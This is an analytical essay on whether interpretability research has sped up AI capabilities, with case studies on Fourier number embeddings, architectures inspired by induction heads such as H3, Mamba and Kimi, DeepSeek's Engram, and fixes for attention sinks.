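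Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were close to perfect on fully trained language models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The small network's method of adding by rotation therefore seems to carry over to at least some large models, although the causal evidence covers fewer models than the probes do. Its five frequencies do not carry over, because they suited a modulus of 113, while the periods in language models suit text with numbers written in base ten.

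### How often mechanisms recur

Small networks that learn modular addition can differ internally. Some transformers trained with different settings learned a different mechanism, called "Pizza" to distinguish it from Nanda and colleagues' "Clock". According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers use only three to eight frequencies, while the number used by networks with a single MLP layer is about half the modulus, or about 56 for a modulus of 113.

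The paper argues that these are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. Earlier, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had treated Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition and looked for a wider principle that also covered other operations, such as combining permutations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in a different kind of network, an image-generating model that did modular addition on pictures and combined the features through the same trigonometric identities.

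Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how abstract the description is. A more abstract description covers more networks but gives an engineer less detail about each one. "Add by rotating" applies to far more networks than "use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52", but someone who wants to change a particular network still has to find out where and how it rotates.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share a mechanism without first having to describe it. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. If two models share a mechanism, a variant of one should resemble the other model about as closely as it resembles its own original. The test could distinguish six known algorithms in 600 small transformers built to solve the same task.

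They then applied it to a task in which a model has to supply the name Mary to complete a sentence about John giving someone a drink. Agreement averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two, which were the only families studied. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters shared its mechanism with one of 2.8 billion. Two small Pythia models agreed with GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

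This generality is narrower than the number patterns suggest. For that task, a developer could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one in the same family, but could not assume it held for a competitor's model. Numbers may be an unusually favourable case, because the text pushes every model towards the same periods. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the training text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the patterns remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The usable structure therefore depends on how numbers appear with each other and with words.

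Barez and colleagues found better evidence that models share algorithms than that they share representations. They list architecture, data and the course of training as sources of difference between models. These results make it risky to assume that a mechanism is specific to one model because researchers have found it in only one. A low grade for generality needs some evidence that other models lack the mechanism.

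### Number embeddings and what they gained

Fourier Number Embedding, or FoNE, is the clearest attempt to turn these findings into a capability. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replace the usual tokens for a number with a single token whose vector holds a cosine and a sine for each digit. For 47, the first pair marks a position 7/10 of the way round a circle and the second a position 47/100 of the way round another:

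47 → (−0.309, −0.951, −0.982, 0.187)

The second circle alone could identify any number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it and easy to confuse. The first circle separates them clearly. A matching output step lets the model predict all the digits of a number at once.

Zhou and colleagues trained models from scratch on arithmetic, using the architecture of Llama 3.2, a small open language model from Meta. FoNE reached 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition with 6,400 examples, while the usual encodings needed 64 times as many (409,600). The table shows results from a larger comparison.

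| Encoding | Tokens for the longest number in decimal addition | Time for one training pass on decimal addition | Accuracy, decimal addition | Accuracy, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 3 min 18 s | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 7 | 11 min 48 s | 99.85% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's own tokens | 3 | 6 min 46 s | 97.94% | 8.05% |

These are large gains on a narrow set of tasks. For data other than arithmetic drills, Zhou and colleagues report that the numbers in a table from a question-answering dataset took an average of 149 tokens with FoNE, compared with 330 with one token per digit. If digits made up 4% of a model's training tokens, the same reduction would cut the total by about 2%. Models that already group digits into threes would save less.

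Interpretability clearly contributed to the design. Zhou and colleagues present FoNE as building on the 2024 study of pre-trained models, which four of FoNE's five authors had written, and also cite Nanda and colleagues' work on grokking. The counterfactual gain is harder to establish, because engineers already had other reasons to try sines and cosines. The original transformer used them in 2017 to encode positions in a text, and computer vision researchers showed in 2020 that they help networks capture fine detail. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses a similar encoding for prices in a recommendation system and credits the computer vision work for it.

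FoNE's experiments also suggest that the details found inside language models were not essential. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, like those in trained models, did about as well as a circle of period 10 alone. A designer who wanted to represent decimal digits on circles would have picked a period of 10 without looking inside a model.

FoNE does not appear to have reached any large general-purpose model. The FoNE paper left combining it with pre-trained models to future work. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) judges FoNE unsuitable as a general encoding because it makes addition simple but not multiplication. The paper instead proposes BitTokens, which store a number's binary code in a single token. It also found that the most advanced language models still split numbers into several tokens and use excessive reasoning for basic calculations.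 *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026), which proposes another way to embed numbers, points out that FoNE leaves the arithmetic itself to the language model.

Research on such encodings continues. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) adds a Fourier-style number encoder to a language model, with periods from a thousandth to a trillion and separate signals for a number's size and sign. Developers of large models may have little reason to adopt these encodings just for correct sums, since doing so requires changes to a model's input, output and training, and a model that can run code can use a calculator instead.

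Shovelain and Mckernon therefore seem to have been wrong about how specific the finding was, but right so far about its risk. A mechanism can recur in many models and still affect only a small part of what they do. The invented example earlier used separate figures for the share of models a finding worked on and the saving it produced. Modular addition would now get a high value for the first and a very low one for the second. Nanda's prediction has also held up, though partly because he spoke of direct usefulness. The modular addition work led to FoNE indirectly, through later studies of much larger models.

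### General methods with specific results

Later researchers reused the technique that revealed the small network's frequencies, applying Fourier transforms to the number embeddings of dozens of other systems. The frequencies themselves were of no use to anyone else. A finding and the method behind it can therefore deserve different grades for generality.

Sparse autoencoders show the same split more sharply. Researchers train each one on the activations at a particular place in a particular model, and its features describe only that place, so a new model requires a new autoencoder. Barez and colleagues also list instability between training runs among the method's problems, so even two autoencoders for the same model may produce different features. A catalogue of one model's features should therefore rank low on generality. But the training procedure works on almost any model whose activations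 a researcher can read, so an improvement to it should rank high.

High generality does not by itself make a method risky, as Hobbhahn and Chan's treatment of superposition shows. Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, but it makes errors when several are active at once. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120° apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction. This gives 1 when only that feature is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is, and setting negative results to zero removes the false signal. If two features are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

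A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing after training. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan ranked this approach below a deeper insight into transformers. Both could apply to many models, so generality explains little of the difference. Their uses to a developer explain it better. The autoencoder lists the features of an existing model, while a theory of how networks pack features might show how to design a model that packs them with fewer errors or less compute.

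No such theory has appeared, so the comparison is still a guess. Superposition is also still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that sparse autoencoders can find readable features where there is no superposition.

The two kinds of work are also less separate than this ranking suggests. Some researchers now build sparsity into the model itself by limiting how many weights or activations a computation can use. This work uses the same basic idea as a sparse autoencoder but changes how developers train the model, so it belongs in a riskier category on the second criterion.

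## Induction heads and the architectures they inspired

Engineers used research on induction heads to design replacements for attention, the component every transformer depends on. This was more ambitious than FoNE, which changed how a model reads numbers. People who argue that interpretability makes AI more capable cite the induction heads work most often.

### How two heads form an induction head

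An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021, after finding it in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. It relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Marie Curie met Marie", with one token per word. The earlier head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that token:

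| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie | None |
| 2 | Curie | Previous token: Marie |
| 3 | met | Previous token: Curie |
| 4 | Marie | Previous token: met |

At position 4, the induction head computes its query from the current token, Marie, and its keys from the records in the last column. The query therefore matches position 2. The head copies the token at that position, and the probability of "Curie" rises. In general, it attends from position i to position j when

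xᵢ = xⱼ₋₁

and raises the probability of xⱼ. A transformer with a single layer cannot do this, because the records have to exist before the induction head can search them. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred together in training.

### Learning from context

Language models predict words late in a text better than words near the start, because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this improvement, called in-context learning, by subtracting the prediction error at the 50th token from the error at the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, most of the in-context learning ability appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. When they altered the architecture so that the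 heads formed at a different time, the jump in in-context learning shifted too. When they switched off the induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply.

Some of the heads matched tokens that were similar but not identical, which would let them continue more abstract patterns. Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads do most of the in-context learning in large models, but they called their evidence preliminary. The evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones, and some other change during the same period of training might explain the correlation.

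Later experiments support a causal role for induction heads in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters fell sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer a partial theory of how induction heads arise. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they proved for a simplified transformer that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and observed that three of these account for the head's appearance. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the text's length.

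Induction heads are therefore a general finding about transformers, which is the kind Hobbhahn and Chan considered riskiest.

### H3

Attention is expensive for long texts because the model compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A state space model (SSM) avoids the comparisons by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, called the state:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

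yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. During training, an SSM can process all positions at once as a convolution, a weighted sum of earlier inputs whose weights depend only on distance. If the convolution uses a fast Fourier transform, the computation for N tokens grows in proportion to N log N, whereas attention's grows with N². At 1,024 tokens, N² is about 100 times N log₂ N, and at 65,536 tokens about 4,000 times. Actual speed-ups are much smaller because graphics chips run attention very efficiently.

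In 2022, SSMs still predicted text clearly worse than transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using two small tests from Olsson and colleagues' account of in-context learning. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears somewhere in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer 2.

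The two existing SSMs they tried, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), failed the tests, so they designed a layer that would pass. They named it H3. Like attention, it computes queries Q, keys K and values V, but it combines them differently:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Suppose the sequence contains the pair "a 3" and later another "a". The shift SSM moves each key along by one position, so the key for "a" is available when the model processes 3. Because the token before 3 was "a", multiplying this key by the value passes the 3 to the diagonal SSM, which stores it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by the query outputs the stored 3. The shift plays the same role as the earlier head in the induction mechanism. Fu, Dao and colleagues sketch the two-head solution in an appendix.

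They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

| Model | Induction-head test (chance: 5%) | Associative recall (chance: 25%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
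| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | Not reported | Not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | Not reported | Not reported | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap, which suggests that the tests had identified a real weakness. But the tests were a rough guide, since S4D did better than GSS on both and still predicted text worse.

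The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters and two attention layers, had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. The largest hybrid's advantage did not hold against Pythia, a newer and stronger transformer with 2.8 billion parameters. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) lists average scores on common-sense questions of 59.1% for Pythia, 58.0% for the largest H3 hybrid and 56.5% for GPT-Neo.

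### Hyena

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 and relied even more openly on interpretability. They cited Olsson and colleagues as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, and described their tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. They added tasks such as counting and arithmetic, and made the recall tasks harder by using longer sequences and more possible tokens.

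Hyena starts with a projection of the input, z¹ = v, and repeats one step:

zⁿ⁺¹ₜ = xⁿₜ · (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)ₜ

The ∗ stands for a convolution with a filter hⁿ that can be as long as the text. Multiplying by xⁿₜ, another projection of the input, makes the result depend on the current token. H3 is the special case with two steps and SSM filters. In Hyena, a small network computes the filters, so longer filters do not need more weights. The amount of computation again grows as N log N.

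On recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. With 355 million parameters, Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a transformer of the same size, and used 18% fewer arithmetic operations in training. If the two perplexities were equal, that saving would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2. At the smallest size tested, around 125 million parameters, Hyena used almost as many operations as the transformer.

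Hyena saves compute by skipping attention's comparisons between tokens. These comparisons make up a larger share of a transformer's total compute when the text is long relative to the model's width, so the saving would be smaller for a wider model trained on texts of the same length. Hyena's arithmetic also ran less efficiently on graphics chips. It became faster than FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, only somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, although at 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast. The 18% saving in compute was for texts of about 2,000 tokens, and Hyena would not have saved any time at that length.

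Poli and colleagues found that models ranked in the same order on their tests as on real text. Gu and Dao later found that H3 and Hyena performed similarly on the induction-head test, which contradicts the earlier comparison, so the ranking may depend on details of the set-up.

### Mamba

Recall tests also shaped Mamba, the best-known successor to H3. Gu and Dao say that they built its central idea on intuition from induction heads and from a task called selective copying, in which a model has to remember certain tokens scattered at random among filler. H3 and Hyena do poorly on selective copying because their filters treat a token according to its distance, whatever it is. Mamba instead computes some of the SSM's parameters from the current token. In the simplest case this gives

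gₜ = σ(w · xₜ + b)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When gₜ is near 0 the model ignores the token and keeps its memory, and when gₜ is near 1 it replaces the memory with the token.

| Layer design | Selective copying |
|---|---|
| S4 (an earlier SSM) | 18.3% |
| Hyena | 30.1% |
| H3 | 57.0% |
| H3 with Mamba's input-dependent SSM | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 99.8% |

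After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction-head test perfectly on sequences of over a million. No other method worked beyond twice its training length. The improvement carried over to language tasks, where a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on common-sense questions, compared with 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice its size. The computation Mamba needs grows in proportion to the length of the text.

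Gu and Dao, however, describe input-dependent memory as a natural idea rather than a discovery from interpretability. They note that the gates in older recurrent networks are an instance of it and that earlier SSMs had tried special cases. Designers had mostly avoided it because it rules out the fast convolution. Mamba made it practical with a new algorithm that keeps the state in the fastest memory on a graphics chip. The tests made the weakness of fixed filters easy to see, but without this algorithm, input-dependent memory would have been too slow to use.

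Tri Dao is an author of all three papers, so they are also less independent than they look. Other researchers did take up the approach. *Zoology* (2023), a paper on measuring and improving recall in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena, and Olsson and colleagues.

### Models that mix attention with cheaper layers

One line of successors leads to a leading model of 2026. The title of the Gated DeltaNet paper describes this recurrent design as an improvement on Mamba2. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) extended Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what the memory keeps, and called the result Kimi Delta Attention. They reported that a model mixing this layer with ordinary attention beat one that used only ordinary attention, on short texts, long texts and in reinforcement learning.

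Kimi Delta Attention is a form of linear attention. In its simplest version, a linear attention layer multiplies each token's key by its value to get a small matrix, and adds this to a running total:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + kᵢ vᵢᵀ

oᵢ = qᵢᵀ Sᵢ

The query reads from the total S, which stays the same size however long the text is. Ordinary attention keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with each token, but it can look up any of them exactly. A total of fixed size eventually mixes some of them together.

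In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on Kimi Delta Attention. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. Moonshot reported that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. As *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains, the company credited this to several changes, including better data, so the contribution of the less compute-intensive attention layers is unknown.

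Recall tests may not have guided every step in the line of published designs from H3 to K3. Zhang and colleagues describe their layer as a way to make better use of limited memory. Gu and Dao had the same aim, which an engineer could pursue without knowing about induction heads. Linear attention dates from 2020, a year before Anthropic described induction heads.

### Engram

DeepSeek's Engram, a memory component for language models, came from a different interpretability finding. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that transformers use several early layers to work out what a familiar name refers to. Its example comes from Patchscopes, a 2024 method that gets a language model to describe its own activations in words. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the description was of a country in the United Kingdom after the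 first two layers, a royal title by layer 4, and Diana herself only at layer 6. Cheng and colleagues consider this wasted computation, because a model could look up a fixed phrase instead.

Engram looks up learned vectors in a very large table. It converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers and retrieves those rows. A gate suppresses the retrieved vector if it does not fit the model's current activations, and the model adds the result to the residual stream.

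Cheng and colleagues tested this in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. They removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and used those parameters for the table, so both versions had 26.7 billion parameters and needed the same compute per token.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
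| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Finding several facts in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

Engram needed 46,000 training steps to reach the prediction error that the ordinary model reached after 50,000. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09, or roughly a month of algorithmic progress if the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. The large improvement on long texts suggests that the prediction error alone understates the benefit.

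Cheng and colleagues had a reason from interpretability to expect that a lookup would help, and they later used interpretability to gather some evidence of why it did. Using the logit lens, they found that the model with Engram approached its final prediction in earlier layers. Its layer 5 was most similar to layer 12 of the ordinary model, as if it had gained extra depth. But the lookup came from N-gram embeddings, an older technique that stores a vector for each short sequence of tokens. Other groups had already revived the technique in 2025 with large tables.

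Cheng and colleagues also relied on tuning where interpretability could have guided them. The Patchscopes result suggests placing the table early, before the model has assembled the name. But they found that layer 2 was best by trying a single table at every layer of a 12-layer model, which did not require knowing the Patchscopes result.

### The dispute over the record

In a 2023 comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Lawrence Chan wrote that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but he knew of none that had contributed to the best models or kept its benefit as models grew. He saw this as an example of the "Bitter Lesson", the pattern in which designs with extra built-in structure lose to simpler methods that use more compute.

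Another commenter asked what exceptions there were besides attention. The answer was skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), layer normalisation (which rescales activations) and better ways of encoding a token's position. These seem to be exceptions to the Bitter Lesson. Nobody in the exchange said they came from interpretability, so they don't contradict Chan's account of the record.

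Kimi K3 is stronger evidence against it. The original post described architectures like H3 as unlikely to become the state of the art, but three years later a relative of H3 fills about three quarters of the attention layers in a leading open model. It is no longer safe to say that nothing in this line of work has lasted, though whether this counts as a lasting interpretability-inspired advance depends on how much of K3's design comes from induction heads.

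The part that has most clearly lasted is the mixture of a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation, and H3's results suggest that this design did not depend on the recall tests. GSS barely beat chance on the induction-head test, but with two attention layers added, it reached a perplexity of 19.8, better than the transformer and only 0.2 behind the H3 hybrid. The attention layers can do the recall, so the other layers don't need to be good at it. GSS's designers had also built hybrids before H3 appeared.

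Chan's verdict should also be judged against architecture research in general. In late 2023, Gu and Dao described an enormous body of work on more efficient versions of attention and judged that none had yet proved effective at scale across different kinds of data. The changes they list as standard in strong transformers are mostly small: rotary position encoding, a gated MLP, simpler normalisation, no constant terms in the linear layers and higher learning rates. All leave attention in place. The failure of H3 and Hyena to replace attention was therefore normal for the field and is weak evidence that interpretability is a poor source of ideas.

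Two cases provide little evidence. If, hypothetically, one in 50 proposed architectures lasts, two proposals will both fail 96% of the time. They would still both fail 81% of the time if interpretability made each one five times as likely to last. Chan likewise argued that each case provides little information because so few advances last, and that a single success could still have a very large effect.

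### Inspiration and cause

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan take the view that interpreting particular networks had produced very few gains that would not have happened anyway. They count the two architecture papers motivated by induction heads as the only clear exceptions. But a paper's stated motivation shows only where its idea came from, which doesn't establish that the gain depended on the interpretability work.

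H3 has the best claim to this. Its designers used the recall tests to diagnose a failure and built a layer to correct it, and perplexity was three points lower than with GSS. But they credit associative recall, one of their two tests, to a 2016 paper on neural network memory, which predates transformers. Someone trying to improve SSMs could have used it without knowing about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues gave researchers a reason to think that such a simple test mattered for real language, which may have led them to the right weakness sooner.

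H3's speed came from FlashConv, a faster way of running convolutions on graphics chips. Fu, Dao and colleagues wrote it, and it was not based on induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, calls FlashConv a direct ancestor of the hardware-aware code in later models. Some of H3's influence on its successors therefore can't be credited to interpretability.

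For the later models, the case that induction heads led to them gets weaker with each one. Mamba's designers used the tests, but their solution had older precedents. Kimi Delta Attention descends from linear attention as well as from Mamba, and other groups were already working on tables similar to Engram's. A reasonable guess is that induction heads brought forward one useful line of research by some months. Nobody has measured this, and measuring it would be very hard because the same few people knew about both the interpretability findings and the alternatives.

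### Exploratory and targeted research

One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* used H3 to argue for a different way of ranking research. Anthropic had studied how transformers work in general, and engineers used the results to improve capabilities. Another team had set out to study models' values and produced activation additions, a form of activation steering that the commenter considered useful for alignment. The commenter argued that most of what a broad search finds will be useful for capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. The commenter therefore expected a solution to superposition to do more harm than good, and was especially worried about research that locates optimisation algorithms inside networks.

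One respondent questioned the step from "easier" to "riskier". If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable alignment method could be extremely valuable if there are hardly any. The history of H3 and Engram gives this argument about counterfactual gain some support, since alternatives to both were readily available. The same respondent argued that targeted research is likely to solve its target problem faster, while broad research is more likely to help with problems that nobody has thought of yet.

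Chan objected that it was unfair to judge exploratory work by how many alignment techniques it had produced, because its aim was general understanding. As a counterexample, he cited inference-time intervention, a technique similar to activation additions. It was inspired by research that was not about values, on a model trained to play the board game Othello.

Choosing a safety-related target doesn't guarantee low risk either. Another commenter worried that research on when models recognise their own situation could help someone make that ability much stronger. Chan asked what mechanistic work would add, since behavioural tests would probably give the same results more easily.

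The most convincing argument for targeted work is that broad studies of transformers tend to produce findings that apply to all transformers, which is how both induction heads and the Patchscopes result reached capability researchers. But the comparison in the thread rests on one example each of targeted and exploratory research, and the exploratory example had been public for longer. The commenter who proposed the comparison also accepted that exploratory researchers could reduce the risk by reporting only the results that bear on a chosen safety problem, which would make choosing what to publish as important as choosing what to study.

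## Attention sinks and whether tuning would have found the fix

Attention sinks are a better test case for counterfactual gain than H3 or Engram, because two groups published nearly the same fix about two years apart. One group found it by working out why some attention heads do almost nothing. The other trained about 30 variants and compared their scores.

### Why attention collects on the first token

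An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention although it carries little information. The name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). The paper plots attention in Meta's Llama-2-7B and shows that the heads in every layer above the bottom two attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is.

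Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax function. A token with score sᵢ receives the share

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A head's attention shares add up to 1 and none of them can be exactly zero, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose an induction head has 1,000 tokens to attend to and none of them match. If every score is 0, each token gets 0.1% of the attention, and the head adds a meaningless average of 1,000 value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token has a score of 10 instead, it gets about 96% of the attention. When its value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

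The first token works well as an attention sink because every other token can attend to it. A token in the middle of a text is available only to the tokens after it, so training has fewer chances to turn it into a sink.

### Keeping the first tokens in memory

Xiao and colleagues first used the finding to change only inference. Attention's store of keys and values grows with the text, so an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. They found that this works until the first token drops out of the store, and then the predictions collapse.

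In the invented example, the other 999 tokens shared about 4% of the attention. Once the first token is gone, softmax scales their combined share up to 100%, about 23 times as much, so their faint noise becomes the head's entire output.

The remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones in memory. It numbers tokens by their place in memory rather than in the original text, so positions never go beyond the range used in training. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

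| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the original initial tokens, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their content. Models vary in how much they depend on them. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. Falcon-7B's perplexity fell from 17.9 with none to 12.1 with one, and adding more made no difference.

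With StreamingLLM, several families of models ran stably on 4 million tokens. The only earlier method of acceptable quality recomputed the recent window for each new token, and StreamingLLM was up to 22 times as fast. A conversation can go on indefinitely, but the model can't use earlier text that has left its memory. Xiao and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face adopted the method in their software for running models. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) still describes the same four-token remedy.

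Tuning would probably have found the fix quickly. An engineer who tried a few ways of choosing which tokens to keep could hardly have missed a fall in perplexity from 5,158 to 5.4, and would not have needed to know the reason for it. The explanation did suggest a change to training. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra learned token at the start of every sample. With only that token and the recent text, the model reached a perplexity of 18.01, while an ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two. The two models performed about equally on standard tests, so at this size the change made streaming simpler without making the model more capable.

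### A gate from studying heads that do nothing

Three months earlier, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had reported the same behaviour in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). They came across it while working on quantisation at Qualcomm, a chip company. Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Eight bits allow only 256 values. In their BERT model, an older transformer that reads text without generating it, the largest activations reached about 735. Spreading 256 values evenly from −735 to 735 puts them almost 6 apart, so most ordinary activations round to zero.

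Bondarenko and colleagues looked for the source of these outliers. Over 97% of them occurred at punctuation marks and at the marker that separates pieces of text. Certain heads gave nearly all their attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small, so the heads barely changed the residual stream. Earlier studies of BERT had already interpreted this pattern as a way for a head to do nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed how it leads to outliers:

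1. To contribute nothing, a head has to put almost all its attention on tokens with small value vectors.
2. Softmax gives the other tokens a share of exactly zero only if the gap between scores is infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart.
3. Normalisation shrinks large activations before they reach the head, so the MLP in the previous layer has to produce enormous ones to keep the gap wide.

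If this is right, a head that could switch itself off directly would not need the outliers. They tried two ways of allowing this. Clipped softmax stretches the shares slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so that exact zeros become possible. The other is a gate:

output = sigmoid(G(x)) ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and G is a small network that computes one number per head for each token. The sigmoid is the same function σ as in Mamba's gate. When the sigmoid's output is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

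With the best clipping settings, BERT's largest activations fell from 735 to about 20. Before conversion to 8 bits, the ordinary model's perplexity was 4.49 and the clipped model's was 4.41. After conversion, the ordinary model's rose to about 1,300 and the clipped model's to only 4.55. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore had a strong result for 8-bit inference but little sign that their changes made a model better at its task. The language models in their main experiments had at most 125 million parameters, and the largest they tried had 1.3 billion.

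### A gate from a sweep of variants

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came out of engineering work, and most of its authors worked on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. Gates were already familiar from LSTMs, and several recent attention designs had added one along with other changes, so nobody knew how much the gate itself contributed. One such design, Switch Heads, uses a gate to choose among alternative sets of attention weights. Qiu and colleagues reduced the alternatives to one, so that the gate only scaled the output. Perplexity still fell from 6.026 to 5.808.

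They then compared over 30 variants, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) with 1.7 billion. They placed gates at five positions in the attention layer. They also varied whether a gate produced one number per head or one per dimension, whether heads shared a gate, and whether it multiplied the signal or added to it. The best version was

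Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where Y is a head's output after it has combined the value vectors, X is the normalised input to the layer and W is a matrix of learned weights. The table shows some of the 15-billion-parameter models, each trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| 50% more query heads | 5.953 | Not reported |
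| Gate on each head's output, one number per dimension | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Gate on each head's output, one number per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gate after the layer's final matrix | 6.017 | Not reported |
| Gate on each head's output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Rescaling each head's output, no gate | 5.847 | Not reported |

The extra query heads added as many parameters as the best gate but helped much less. The gate slowed the model by under 2% and made training more stable. In one set-up, the ordinary model failed at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated one improved. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary one.

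The dense models allow a rough estimate of the compute saved. The gate lowered perplexity from 7.50 to 7.40 with 400 billion training tokens, and from 6.18 to 6.13 with 3.5 trillion. If the logarithm of perplexity falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between those two points, the ordinary model would need about 10% to 15% more training to match the gated one. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 to 1.15, or one to two months of progress if the compute needed halves every eight months, as assumed for Engram. The estimate is rough because the runs also differed in batch size and learning rate.

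### What the analysis explained afterwards

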